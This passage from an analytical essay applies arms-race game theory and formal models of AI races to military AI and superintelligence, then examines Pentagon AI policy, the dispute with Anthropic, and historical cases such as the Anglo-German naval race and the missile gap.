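Richardson described his equations as "what people would do if they did not stop to think". As Fearon points out, the states in them respond automatically and make no decisions. Game theory models the decision as a choice by each of two states, A and B, to hold back or to race. What each should do depends on how it ranks the four possible outcomes. In the tables below, 4 is a state's best outcome and 1 is its worst, and A's ranking is listed first.

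In the prisoner's dilemma, each state would most like to be the only one armed:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each state is better off racing whatever the other does, so A and B both race and get 2 each, although both prefer the 3 each they would get from mutual restraint. If they face the choice only once, promises don't help, since each would gain by breaking them. If they expect to face it many times, each can make its restraint conditional on the other's. Jervis suggests splitting one large bargain into many small ones so that a single betrayal does little harm. But conditional restraint only works if each side can see what the other did last time. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye 1985) lists the ability to tell cooperation from cheating among the conditions for success, and military AI makes it difficult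 to tell them apart.

In the stag hunt, which takes its name from a story by Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a rabbit, mutual restraint is everyone's first choice:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In this case, neither state gains by cheating. Each builds up its weapons only if it fears that the other will, so the remedy is reassurance. Inspection can be enough by itself if it shows each state that the other is holding back.

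Chicken differs in that a race by both is the worst outcome of all:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| A races | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

In a game of Chicken, state A should hold back if it is sure that state B will race. Each state therefore has a reason to look unwilling to back down, for instance by announcing a programme that it cannot easily cancel. Reassurance can backfire, because a state known for its caution invites the other to press ahead. The two states need a way to back down after committing themselves, or a trade in which each gives way on something. Chicken describes a crisis better than a build-up that lasts for years.

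Governments have to draw up these tables themselves. A British army memorandum of 1903, which Jervis reprints, considered whether to build a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared Britain building alone, Russia building alone and both building, and recommended going ahead. It never mentioned the option of neither building. An official who omits that outcome will conclude that racing is the best choice even in the stag hunt, where both sides most want mutual restraint.

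The two sides may also rank the outcomes differently. A government that expects better targeting software to win wars will want it whatever its rival does, while another might gladly give up autonomous weapons if it could be sure that everyone else had. *Arms Races and Cooperation*, an article in *World Politics*, examines how unilateral restraint, tacit bargaining and formal negotiation work under these differing preferences. It lists bluffing, poor intelligence, misread signals and imperfect control over one's own side as obstacles.

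### When fear of a shared disaster makes restraint pay

A prisoner's dilemma can become a stag hunt if racing is dangerous enough to the racer. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, works out how dangerous racing has to be. The paper is about superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance at virtually all economically relevant work, and the fear is that nobody could control it.

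Two states each choose to pause or race. Winning safely is worth 1. Losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so that if W = 1 the loser gets nothing. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its creation, which costs both states C. A state that races against a pausing rival also improves its odds. For equally capable states, with the paper's lower setting for technological uncertainty, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 82%. With W = 1, the paper's formulas give one of these states the following payoffs:

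| Cost of disaster (C) | Both pause | It races alone | Both race | It pauses alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma. The middle row is a stag hunt, in which mutual restraint is the best outcome but each state would still race if it expected the other to. In the bottom row, each state does better by pausing, whatever its rival does. The game changes at C values of about 1.6 and 8.9, so restraint is safe without any trust only if a government thinks losing control is almost nine times as bad as winning is good. Both thresholds are lower if the winner's advantage is smaller.

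Jervis argued that making a breakdown more harmful can turn the game into chicken. In chicken, disaster happens only if both states race, so each still does best by racing alone. The result is different here because a single racer can ruin both states, which removes the temptation to race alone.

However, the bottom row depends on the model's odd assumption that a state that pauses against a racer still wins 18% of the time, which sounds more like slow, careful development than a moratorium. If a paused state could never win, pausing alone would be worth −0.15C and racing together would be worth 0.425 − 0.15C, so racing would be the better reply to a racer however large C was. The stag hunt would remain after this change, so the paper's case for restraint is much stronger where the states can verify each other's pause.

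When rivals are unequal, one may pause while the other races. If the leader would win 88% of even contests and C is 2, the formulas have the leader pausing and the laggard racing to catch up. Equal rivals can also split this way if they disagree about the danger, with a government that puts C at 10 pausing while one that puts it at 1 races past it. The model itself uses the same C for both states, and differing beliefs are left to later work.

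Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly fear a loss of control. They cite a 2023 open letter with over 30,000 signatures, opinion polls, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year. This evidence shows that people are worried, but not that any government considers the danger greater than the potential gains. US policy since then suggests the opposite, from *Winning the Race* in 2025 to the White House order of June 2026 to adopt AI faster.

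Most military AI would belong in the top row in any case, because when a drone picks the wrong target, the people who die are near the drone, and the state that built it loses little compared with what it hopes to gain. AI used in nuclear warning systems fits the lower rows better, because a false alarm on one side could lead to the destruction of both. Even there, the calculation assumes that a country makes decisions as a single person would. The paper concedes that a governing party facing an election every four years may prefer a short-term gain to the restraint that would serve the country better.

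## Why states in a race accept more risk

Rivalry may also lead each state to choose less testing and weaker security for its weapons than both sides would prefer. This claim is separate from the claim that rivals arm more. Two states could keep their budgets flat and still skip tests to field a system first, while a state that doubled its spending could put much of the increase into testing. The Pentagon's $54.6 billion request for autonomous warfare is therefore not evidence for or against the claim that rivalry reduces testing and security.

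Some shortcuts are reasonable. An army that loses soldiers to drones every day may be right to field a jammer that fails one time in five. The claim concerns shortcuts that neither side would want to take if it could be sure the other would refrain, as in the prisoner's dilemma. This can happen only if being careful takes time and the delay affects who wins.

### A rival close behind

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple model of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice*. They modelled teams racing to create the first very powerful AI, but they think the model also fits other technology races in which finishing first brings a large advantage. The version below has two states instead of teams.

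Each state has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score is c − s, and the state with the higher score wins. The winner's system then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A disaster leaves both states with 0. If the system works, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A state with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

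Suppose each state knows the other's capability, and one of them leads by D. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without letting the laggard overtake it:

- If the leader wins with safety s, the laggard gets s(1 − e) on average.
- To win instead, the laggard has to make up the gap by dropping its own safety to just below s − D. It would then get about s − D.
- Overtaking pays if s − D is greater than s(1 − e), i.e. if s is greater than D/e.

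The leader therefore chooses a safety level of D/e, or complete safety if D/e is 1 or more, which matches the paper's result. With e = 0.5 and D = 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60%.

In this example, the leader can expect a payoff of 0.4 and the laggard 0.2. If both had taken full precautions, the leader would still have won, and they would have received 1 and 0.5. The threat that the laggard might overtake the leader is enough to reduce both payoffs by 60%, even though the laggard never finishes its system.

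The risk of disaster depends on the lead and the enmity as follows:

| Leader's advantage (D) | Risk if e = 0.5 | Risk if e = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% |

The top row, in which equal rivals take no precautions, is hard to believe. It follows from the assumption that even the slightest advantage in score guarantees a win. The general pattern, that risk is highest between closely matched and hostile rivals, is more plausible.

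A bigger lead can sometimes raise the risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models when states deploy a technology before learning to make it safe. In the model, a moderately hostile laggard does this only if it catches up with the leader. But according to a later paper on technology races, a wider gap raises the risk in an earlier version of the model when enmity is high.

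### Whether it helps to know where the rival stands

Armstrong and colleagues found that better information about a rival can increase the danger when states choose how careful to be, whereas in models of ordinary arms races it usually reduces the danger. They compared three situations, in which each state knows neither its own capability nor its rival's, only its own, or both. Capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. The larger μ is, the more capability matters compared with cutting corners.

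For two states with e = 0.5, the paper's formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Maximum capability (μ) | Neither state knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

A state that doesn't know its own capability can't tell whether a shortcut would make the difference, so it has little reason to take one. A state that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak. Disaster then becomes likely when both states are weak, because otherwise a strong state wins. When each state also knows the other's capability, disaster becomes likely when the two are close, even if both are strong. As μ rises, pairs of weak states become rare faster than pairs of close ones, so in the bottom row full information is more dangerous than each state knowing only its own capability.

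Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped the assumption that the higher score always wins. In their model, a higher score only improves the odds, and a parameter m, which they call decisiveness, determines by how much. If k₁ and k₂ are the two scores, the first state wins with probability

exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂))

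A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if m = 1, 65% if m = 6 and 99% if m = 50. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches D/e, so the earlier result is a special case of this one.

They found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state has little reason to risk disaster for a shortcut that barely improves its chances. Decisiveness also determines whether openness makes a race safer. In the case they plot, with enmity at 0.9, full information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness (m) is above about 6. Below that, openness is safer, because rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less, and this lowers the danger by more than the recklessness of rivals who discover that they are close raises it.

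The danger also grows if the losing state can cause a disaster, for instance by running risky tests during the race. Each state's precautions then provide only part of the protection, so each state takes fewer precautions. Under the formula, the level of safety they choose falls by up to 45% if neither state knows its own capability, both contribute equally to the risk, and enmity is 0.9.

It therefore matters how decisive military AI will be. Scharre argues that learning to use a technology matters more than having it first, which implies a low m. A state would then gain little by fielding a targeting tool a month early, and the kind of openness Kreps favours would probably reduce the risk. If a small lead could settle the contest permanently, as some people expect of superintelligence, m would be high and openness could make rivals more reckless.

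The historical evidence for the model is suggestive at best. Emery-Xu and colleagues point to the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, when estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, American, German and Soviet physicists still published important results. They became more secretive and hurried as success came to look more certain. But war had also broken out in Europe in 1939, which could explain the change just as well. Their other example from the bomb project is the physicist Edward Teller's fear that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Before the first test, his colleagues calculated that this was improbable, so it isn't clear that the race led them to skip any precautions.

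### When a shared danger slows both sides

In the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Emery-Xu and colleagues, each state chooses its level of safety once, but real competitors can watch each other and adjust. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising firms that can do this. Fudenberg and Koh suggest only in a footnote that their results "might also apply" to competition between the United States and China.

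Each firm can change its speed of development at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Knowledge of how to make the technology safe advances at a fixed speed, g, whatever the firms do. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm has not gone beyond the level of technology that this knowledge can make safe. Once it does, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can strike at any time. The alternative to racing is "pacing", in which the firms advance only as fast as safety knowledge does.

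A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. The effective hazard is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing forever exactly as unattractive as it is in the model. What the firms do depends on how this hazard compares with two thresholds:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and the firms cannot sustain joint pacing.
- Between that and (1 − g)α, either racing or pacing can sustain itself.
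- Above (1 − g)α, pacing can sustain itself but permanent racing cannot, because a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing.

The thresholds differ because a firm loses more by slowing down alone than by slowing down together with its rival. Racing adds 1 − g more capability per unit of time than pacing does. If both firms slow down, each loses the profit from its own extra capability but avoids the harm from its rival's, for a net loss of α − β per unit of capability. A firm that slows down alone loses the full α.

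With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Suppose the effective hazard is 0.9 and the firms discount future profits at a rate of 3. Pacing together forever is then worth 0.40 per unit of current profit to each firm, and racing together forever is worth 0.34. Both firms would be better off if both paced, but neither gains by slowing down if its rival will race regardless. This is again a stag hunt, in which each side's restraint depends on trusting the other.

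Faster safety research makes restraint easier. If g were 0.9, the thresholds would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a hazard of 0.9 would be well above both. But even then, a leading firm would keep racing if safety had fallen too far behind, because it would lose growth by pausing and remain exposed to disaster for a long time while safety caught up.

Secrecy makes restraint harder in the middle range. A firm that paces relies on its rival to do the same, and on being able to respond if it doesn't. If a rival's progress becomes visible only after a delay, L, a firm that cheats can build a lead of L(1 − g) before it is detected. With the numbers above and a constant hazard of 0.9, the paper's formulas imply that firms can sustain pacing only if the delay is at most about 0.61 units of time, which is long enough for a racing firm to more than triple its profits against a rival that stands still. Above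 the upper threshold, firms can sustain pacing however long the delay.

Fudenberg and Koh therefore favour transparency, whereas Armstrong and colleagues warned that information can be dangerous. The results are compatible. When states choose only once, learning a rival's position shows them whether a shortcut would benefit them, but when they can react to each other's choices, it also lets them detect cheating and respond to it.

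States would probably find pacing harder than these firms do. A company eventually has to sell its AI system, which reveals roughly how good it is, but an army can keep a weapon secret for years. The disaster in the model also ends everything for both sides. Few failures of military AI would do that, though a false warning of nuclear attack might.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, distinguishes each competitor's desire to win from its bearing only part of the danger it creates. In his model, which is also about companies, three racing AI laboratories pass through a critical period of development in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule. These numbers are illustrative, because he chose the 18 months and a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed as inputs. The more useful result is that restraint by one laboratory achieves much less than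 a rule that binds all three. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which six technology companies accepted safety controls and audits in September 2026. The accord doesn't limit speed, so in his model each company still gains as much as before from going faster.

### An experiment with 338 people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race of this kind. They recruited participants online, paired them and asked each to play a company developing a technology. In every round, a participant chose Safe, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps and earned 1.4 more points. The race lasted at least five rounds and then ended at random.

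Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and a tie split the prize. But winners, and those who tied, could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

Both preregistered hypotheses failed. Participants who faced a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those who faced 60%. Participants' general appetite for risk, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices either.

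After their original predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns in the choices of 338 participants. The clearest was that people copied their rivals. When the race was level and a participant had just played Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. Participants who were behind also seemed to take more risk than those who were ahead. Exploratory findings like these are more likely to be flukes, so a new experiment would have to confirm them.

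The effect of being ahead or behind is especially uncertain. It was statistically significant in one of the two full models (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). In both models, this effect applied when both players had just chosen Safe. When a participant had just played Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect was small and in the opposite direction.

Participants may also have chosen Unsafe for a simpler reason than fear of falling behind. Only those who won or tied could suffer a setback, so someone sure to lose could choose Unsafe at no risk and collect the extra points. A real state that is behind in a race has no such protection if its untested weapon fails.

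Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show whether competition made people less careful than they would have been alone. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they held the competition constant and that their estimates are not causal, although the word "drives" in their title implies causation. However, participants often chose Unsafe even when they could lose everything they had won by doing so, which suggests that a large risk to oneself is not enough to make people careful.

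### What the Pentagon has ordered

US officials have said openly that they are willing to trade care for speed. Secretary Pete Hegseth set out the AI strategy of the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, in a January 2026 memo to senior leaders. He wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). Alignment usually means that an AI system does what its makers or users intend, though Hegseth doesn't define the word in the memo.

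Hegseth ordered officials to get the newest AI models to the armed forces within 30 days of public release. He created a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by law. Officials must measure how fast they deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions, but he did not ask for a separate measure of errors or accidents.

His wording on testing is ambiguous. He called for eliminating "blockers" to data sharing, test and evaluation, certification, and other activities, which could mean that officials should test faster, not skip tests. But his list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he sees testing as one of the obstacles. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports similar remarks by Hegseth, who said that the department now treats such barriers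 as "operational risks". Any tests that Congress has written into law are still compulsory.

The same list includes authorisations to operate, the approvals that software needs before it can run on a military network. Much of the approval process involves checking the software's security. Hegseth wants one office to accept another's approval more readily. This could remove needless duplication, but a flaw that the first office misses would spread to every network that relies on its approval.

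The strategy is strong evidence that the Pentagon's leaders accept more risk and cite a race to justify it, but weaker evidence that the race is the real cause. Hegseth also wrote that the United States is ahead, and in the model of Armstrong and colleagues a state with a comfortable lead can be careful. Either he thinks the lead is small or he has other reasons to hurry. One such reason appears in the memo, where he dismisses many existing procedures as relics of older technology and ways of fighting. The order to move faster also doesn't establish how much testing units have actually dropped.

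In June the President extended the approach to the intelligence agencies and others through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced a Biden administration memorandum. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from prioritizing caution to prioritizing speed of adoption.

According to Ondrejka (2026), in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, the memorandum tells the government to give national security staff the most capable models "without delay", but also calls for a national test range for AI and standard methods of validating it. CADE's *White House directs faster AI adoption across US national security agencies* likewise reports that agencies must maintain oversight of reliability and accountability. But the test range depends on funding from Congress, so agencies could adopt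 the models well before it is built.

### The dispute over Anthropic's limits

In his strategy, Hegseth also made the demand that led to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and gave officials 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Anthropic refused to give up its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

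The Pentagon has a reasonable case for wanting control, because a commander can't plan around a tool that its supplier might withdraw in the middle of a war. NSPM-11 bars vendors from disabling systems on which forces depend, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. But a supplier can agree never to switch a system off and still prohibit certain uses, and the memorandum leaves companies less room to set such limits. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) that agency heads must end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the administration's policy.

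Only part of the dispute supports the claim that racing makes states less careful. Limits on domestic surveillance protect citizens and have little to do with a rival's weapons. The limit on autonomous weapons is more relevant. It restricts what the model may do and requires no testing, but it guards against an unreliable model because a human still has to make the final decision.

Without such terms, the remaining limits are the law and the Pentagon's own rules. Crowell & Moring expects the Pentagon to update its main policy on autonomous weapons soon, and possibly to change it radically. Other suppliers can't be relied on to preserve the limits either, because a company that refuses a contract may lose it to a competitor that accepts. Gan's finding about unilateral restraint therefore probably applies here too.

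### Why armed forces test anyway

Even in a race, armed forces have their own reasons to test weapons, because unreliable weapons lose wars. If a targeting system confuses tanks with tractors, the army using it wastes ammunition and loses soldiers. Ondrejka, chief technology officer of Onebrief, argues that a commander is better off with a tool that has already failed in testing than with one that fails in a crisis. Onebrief sells planning software to military commands, and he acknowledges a commercial interest in test ranges, but his argument holds regardless.

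The risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model depends partly on their assumption that a disaster hurts both sides equally. If a failure instead harmed only the state whose system failed, the laggard would get 1 − e whether or not the leader's system worked. With e = 0.5, overtaking would then be worthwhile only if s − D were greater than 0.5. A leader that is ahead by 0.2 could raise its safety from 0.4 to 0.7, which would cut the risk of failure from 60% to 30%. The laggard has less reason to hurry when the leader's mistakes can't hurt it. But with no rival, the leader would choose complete safety, so the race would still cause a 30% risk of failure.

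The reply is most convincing for weapons whose failures are easy to see. Ukraine can learn within days whether a new guidance computer helps its drones hit their targets. The faults in the drones that the Pentagon chose for Replicator also came to light. But planning and decision-support software, as Ondrejka points out, can fail without anyone noticing. It might give a confident but wrong prediction of what an enemy will do, and nobody would find out until a commander relied on it in a crisis. States have even less peacetime experience of how a nuclear warning system would perform in a real attack.

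Self-interest does not always prevent harm, even when the stakes are high. Nuclear-armed states had strong reasons to avoid accidents with their own weapons, but accidents still happened. A state also gains less from preventing harm to others, such as civilians in the country where it is fighting.

Self-interest protects security least, because poor security may do no visible harm for a long time. A drone's owner can see that something is wrong when it misses its target, but a network can work normally for months after an intruder gets in. An officer who rushed the network's approval may therefore look successful until the intruder acts.

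## What past arms races show about how races run

Governments race with poor information, divided cabinets and budgets to defend, and models of arms races leave out most of this. Historians have good records of six cases: the British-German battleship race, the treaty that halted a later battleship race, the bomber and missile gaps, the wartime atomic bomb, Soviet biological weapons and American nuclear alert flights. Six famous cases can show how races go wrong, but not how often. They also involved ships, bombs and germs, whereas military AI is mostly software, which is hard to count, easy to copy and made largely by companies.

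### Battleships and the scare of 1909

Germany's Navy Law of 1898 provided for 19 battleships, and a second law doubled the number to 38 two years later. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, the navy secretary, didn't plan to match Britain ship for ship. According to Sondhaus's *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910*, naval strategists of the time believed that a fleet two-thirds the size of its opponent had an even chance of winning. *Was the Anglo-German Naval Race a Mirage* (Seligmann, 2016) explains that if Germany had 60 battleships, Britain would need at least 90 to be sure of victory, and that Tirpitz thought Britain could neither pay for nor crew so many.

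In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, which had ten 12-inch guns and could reach 21 knots, faster than any other battleship afloat. World History Encyclopedia's *The Anglo-German Arms Race* says it was built in just 12 months. Dreadnought made every older battleship obsolete, so Britain's large lead in older ships now gave it little advantage.

However, Britain still had its shipyards and a head start with the new design. Around the end of 1907, it had nine of the new ships finished or under construction, and Germany had four. Similarly, a new way of training AI might make older models nearly worthless, including the leader's, but the leader would keep its data centres and engineers.

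Sondhaus lists every ship of the new type, both battleships and the faster, more lightly armoured battlecruisers. Sorted by the budget year that paid for them, the totals are:

| Budget year | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| 1905–06 | 4 | 0 |
| 1906–07 | 3 | 2 |
| 1907–08 | 3 | 3 |
| 1908–09 | 2 | 4 |
| 1909–10 | 10 | 4 |
| 1910–11 | 5 | 4 |
| 1911–12 | 5 | 4 |
| 1912–13 | 5 | 2 |
| 1913–14 | 5 | 3 |

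The British figure for 1909–10 includes two ships that Australia and New Zealand paid for. The German column leaves out the Blücher, a hybrid that historians classify in different ways.

Britain responded to German building unevenly, rather than smoothly as Richardson's equations would suggest. Its Liberal government wanted the money for social programmes and cut its orders while Germany was raising its own. It then ordered far more than before in a single year, because of an estimate of how many ships Germany would soon have. In January 1909 the foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told the German ambassador that Germany would have at least 13 of the new ships by 1912, and possibly 17 or 21 if its yards worked at full capacity. British officials had heard that German yards had begun two ships before the budget year that would pay for them. They also knew that the arms maker Krupp had expanded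 its works and that Germany was buying unusual amounts of nickel, a material for guns and armour.

In Parliament that March, the prime minister assumed Germany would have 17 ships by the spring of 1912, and the leader of the opposition assumed 21. The government had proposed building four ships, and four more if necessary. Conservative newspapers took up the slogan "we want eight, and we won't wait". By the end of July, Parliament had authorised all eight.

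Germany had started only one ship early, by one month. By the end of March 1912 it had finished nine ships of the new type and Britain had finished 15. The scare had some basis, because without the ships of the 1909 programme Britain would have had 12 by October 1912, fewer than Germany. The first four ships of that programme would have raised the British total to 16. Britain ordered the other four in response to a German acceleration that did not happen.

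The mistake came partly from taking a decision by Krupp for one by the German government. Tirpitz told his naval attaché in London to explain that Krupp had gathered materials in expectation of contracts, not on government orders, but the message reached the British too late to affect the debate. Grey had also proposed that each country's attachés inspect the other's shipyards. Germany refused because Tirpitz wanted to hide the design of his newest ships. He was not trying to hide how many there were, but the refusal helped sustain the false alarm about their number.

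This error could easily recur with AI, because companies buy most of the chips and build most of the data centres. A foreign intelligence service that sees a sudden rise in orders may be unable to tell whether the buyer expects more customers or a secret military contract. By contrast, Krupp's nickel had a fairly obvious purpose, because the company made guns and armour.

Tirpitz kept seeking more ships for the German navy even after he all but admitted to a fellow admiral, in May 1909, that Germany had lost the naval race with Britain. In *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*, Bönker (2015) writes that the navy's leaders struggled until 1914 to admit defeat, though he thinks clear-headed observers in both countries saw almost from the start that Germany would lose. Britain paid for its ships by taxing the rich, which led to a constitutional crisis. The German chancellor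 lost a vote on his tax reform and resigned, and German critics wanted the money to go to the army instead. When war came in 1914, Britain had 45 dreadnought-type ships in service or under construction and Germany had 26.

Historians disagree about whether Britain and Germany could have ended their naval race by agreement. By the end of 1909 Tirpitz would accept 15 British ships for every 10 German ones, and the British navy wanted 16. Sondhaus concludes that the race would most likely have ended if numbers had been the only issue. But Germany also wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a European war, and Britain refused. Bönker thinks the talks were bound to fail, because neither side would accept a disadvantage and both had shipbuilders, newspapers and voters who wanted a large navy. On either view, knowing how many ships the other side had was not enough to end the race.

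Some historians also question whether Britain was racing Germany. They argue that its admirals worried more about French and Russian cruisers and cited the German fleet to get money from the Treasury. Seligmann rejects this, noting that Britain had ordered 32 of the new battleships by August 1914 and stationed all of them facing Germany. Bönker's account fits the dates best: other rivals and global commitments drove British policy until after 1906, and Germany became a main concern by 1908. Historians with access to the archives still disagree about who was responding to whom, so outsiders should be cautious about motives in a competition whose records are secret.

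### The missile gap

American fears in the 1950s followed a similar course. From about 1955, US officials worried about a "bomber gap", and analysts predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have several hundred long-range bombers, but it built far fewer. As that fear faded, Americans began to worry about intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could reach the United States from Soviet territory. The Soviet Union tested its first ICBM in August 1957 and launched the satellite Sputnik in October.

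Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection that the CIA published, reprint a table comparing an American estimate, adopted in February 1960, with what analysts later established:

| Date | Actual Soviet ICBM launchers | Agreed US estimate | US Air Force's own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
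| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The agreed estimate of Soviet missiles for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. Analysts had watched the Soviet Union test its missile repeatedly and reasonably inferred that it would soon deploy the missile in large numbers. But the missile was too unwieldy, so Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few and wait for a better one. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had announced in February 1959 that his country had organised mass production of such missiles, and a CIA paper that June accepted this as fact.

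Some evidence suggested that the estimates of Soviet missiles were too high. In early 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the test range. A CIA analyst calculated that a force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had found any trace of them. The Air Force replied that American spying was missing the evidence. Spy planes had photographed only part of the country, so the Air Force's critics could not prove that the missiles weren't somewhere else.

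Several groups gained from the error. Air Force generals wanted more bombers and missiles, and the Air Force gave the highest estimates. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, estimated about 50 missiles for mid-1961, still 12 times the actual number. Opposition senators, including John F. Kennedy, used the supposed gap against President Eisenhower. Khrushchev looked stronger during his disputes with the West over Berlin. But the bluff also harmed him, because Soviet successes in 1957 had led the United States to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes.

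The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) claims that the intelligence estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it. The agency was judging its own work, but the claim is plausible, because so many people wanted a high count of Soviet missiles that a better estimate alone would not have ended the argument.

Satellites did the most to settle how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union had. After 13 failures, the first fully successful Corona satellite, in August 1960, returned more usable pictures of the country than all 24 flights by U-2 spy planes. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the West, reported in the spring of 1961 that Khrushchev was bluffing. That September, the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), a then-secret estimate by the US intelligence agencies, cut the estimated number of Soviet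 launchers to between 10 and 25.

The agencies had good coverage of only a little more than half of the most likely areas, yet their forecast of 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963 included the true figure, 91. The Air Force dissented and put the mid-1961 number at about 50. A fuller text, the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61, September 21* (1961), records 39 launch operations from the main test range that year by mid-September. It also notes that failures were more frequent than ever before, so a count of launches alone could have made a struggling programme look strong.

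The correction came too late to stop the American build-up. The United States was ahead by 1961, but it still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967. Evidence that a rival is weaker than expected doesn't automatically reverse a build-up once a government has chosen contractors and bases.

### Why AI is harder to count than missiles

Outsiders now judge Chinese military AI largely from patents, tenders and official speeches, much as they once judged the Soviet missile force from test launches and Khrushchev's boasts. Analysts assumed then that a large Soviet deployment would follow, and they may make the same assumption about Chinese military AI.

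They would also have more trouble correcting the mistake. According to the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, American satellites found Soviet launch complexes and showed the number and type of their launchers. A launcher, unlike a data centre, has only one purpose. Building a new missile site also took the Soviet Union well over a year, so a good count stayed roughly right for months. An armed force can copy a program onto thousands of drones in far less time if it has suitable hardware. Counting drones is possible, but two drones that look identical may carry very different software.

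Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that even direct tests of AI give imprecise and often mistaken results. They expect rivals to reach different conclusions about the balance of power, so two countries could go to war, each expecting to win. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, whether or not it is true. A government that wrongly thinks its opponent is about to gain a decisive weapon might attack to prevent it. The missile gap is partly reassuring, because the United States enormously overestimated its rival but responded by building more weapons rather than attacking.

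Commercial AI is more visible than Soviet missiles were. Companies have to show customers what their models can do, and anyone with access to a model can test it. This gives rivals a fair idea of each country's general level of technology, but much less information about what its army has added. Visibility is also as uneven as it was in the 1950s, when Soviet officials could follow America's missile debate in its newspapers while the United States struggled to find a single Soviet missile site.

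Governments sometimes underestimate their rivals too. US intelligence thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for the first Soviet atomic bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. A government that divided every alarming estimate by 40 would sometimes be badly surprised.

### The atomic bomb without a German rival

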